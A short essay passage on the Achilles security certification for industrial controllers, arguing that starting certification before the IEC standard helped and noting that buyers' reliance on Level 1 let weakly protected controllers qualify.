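The industrial record gives some support to starting certification early. Achilles began in 2007, more than a decade before the IEC standard for the security functions of components, and manufacturers repaired faults to pass it. If Wurldtech had waited for the standard, plants would have kept installing controllers that a stray broadcast could stop. A drawback of starting early was that large buyers wrote Achilles Level 1 into their purchasing rules, which a manufacturer could satisfy with a controller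 that took commands from anyone on the network.
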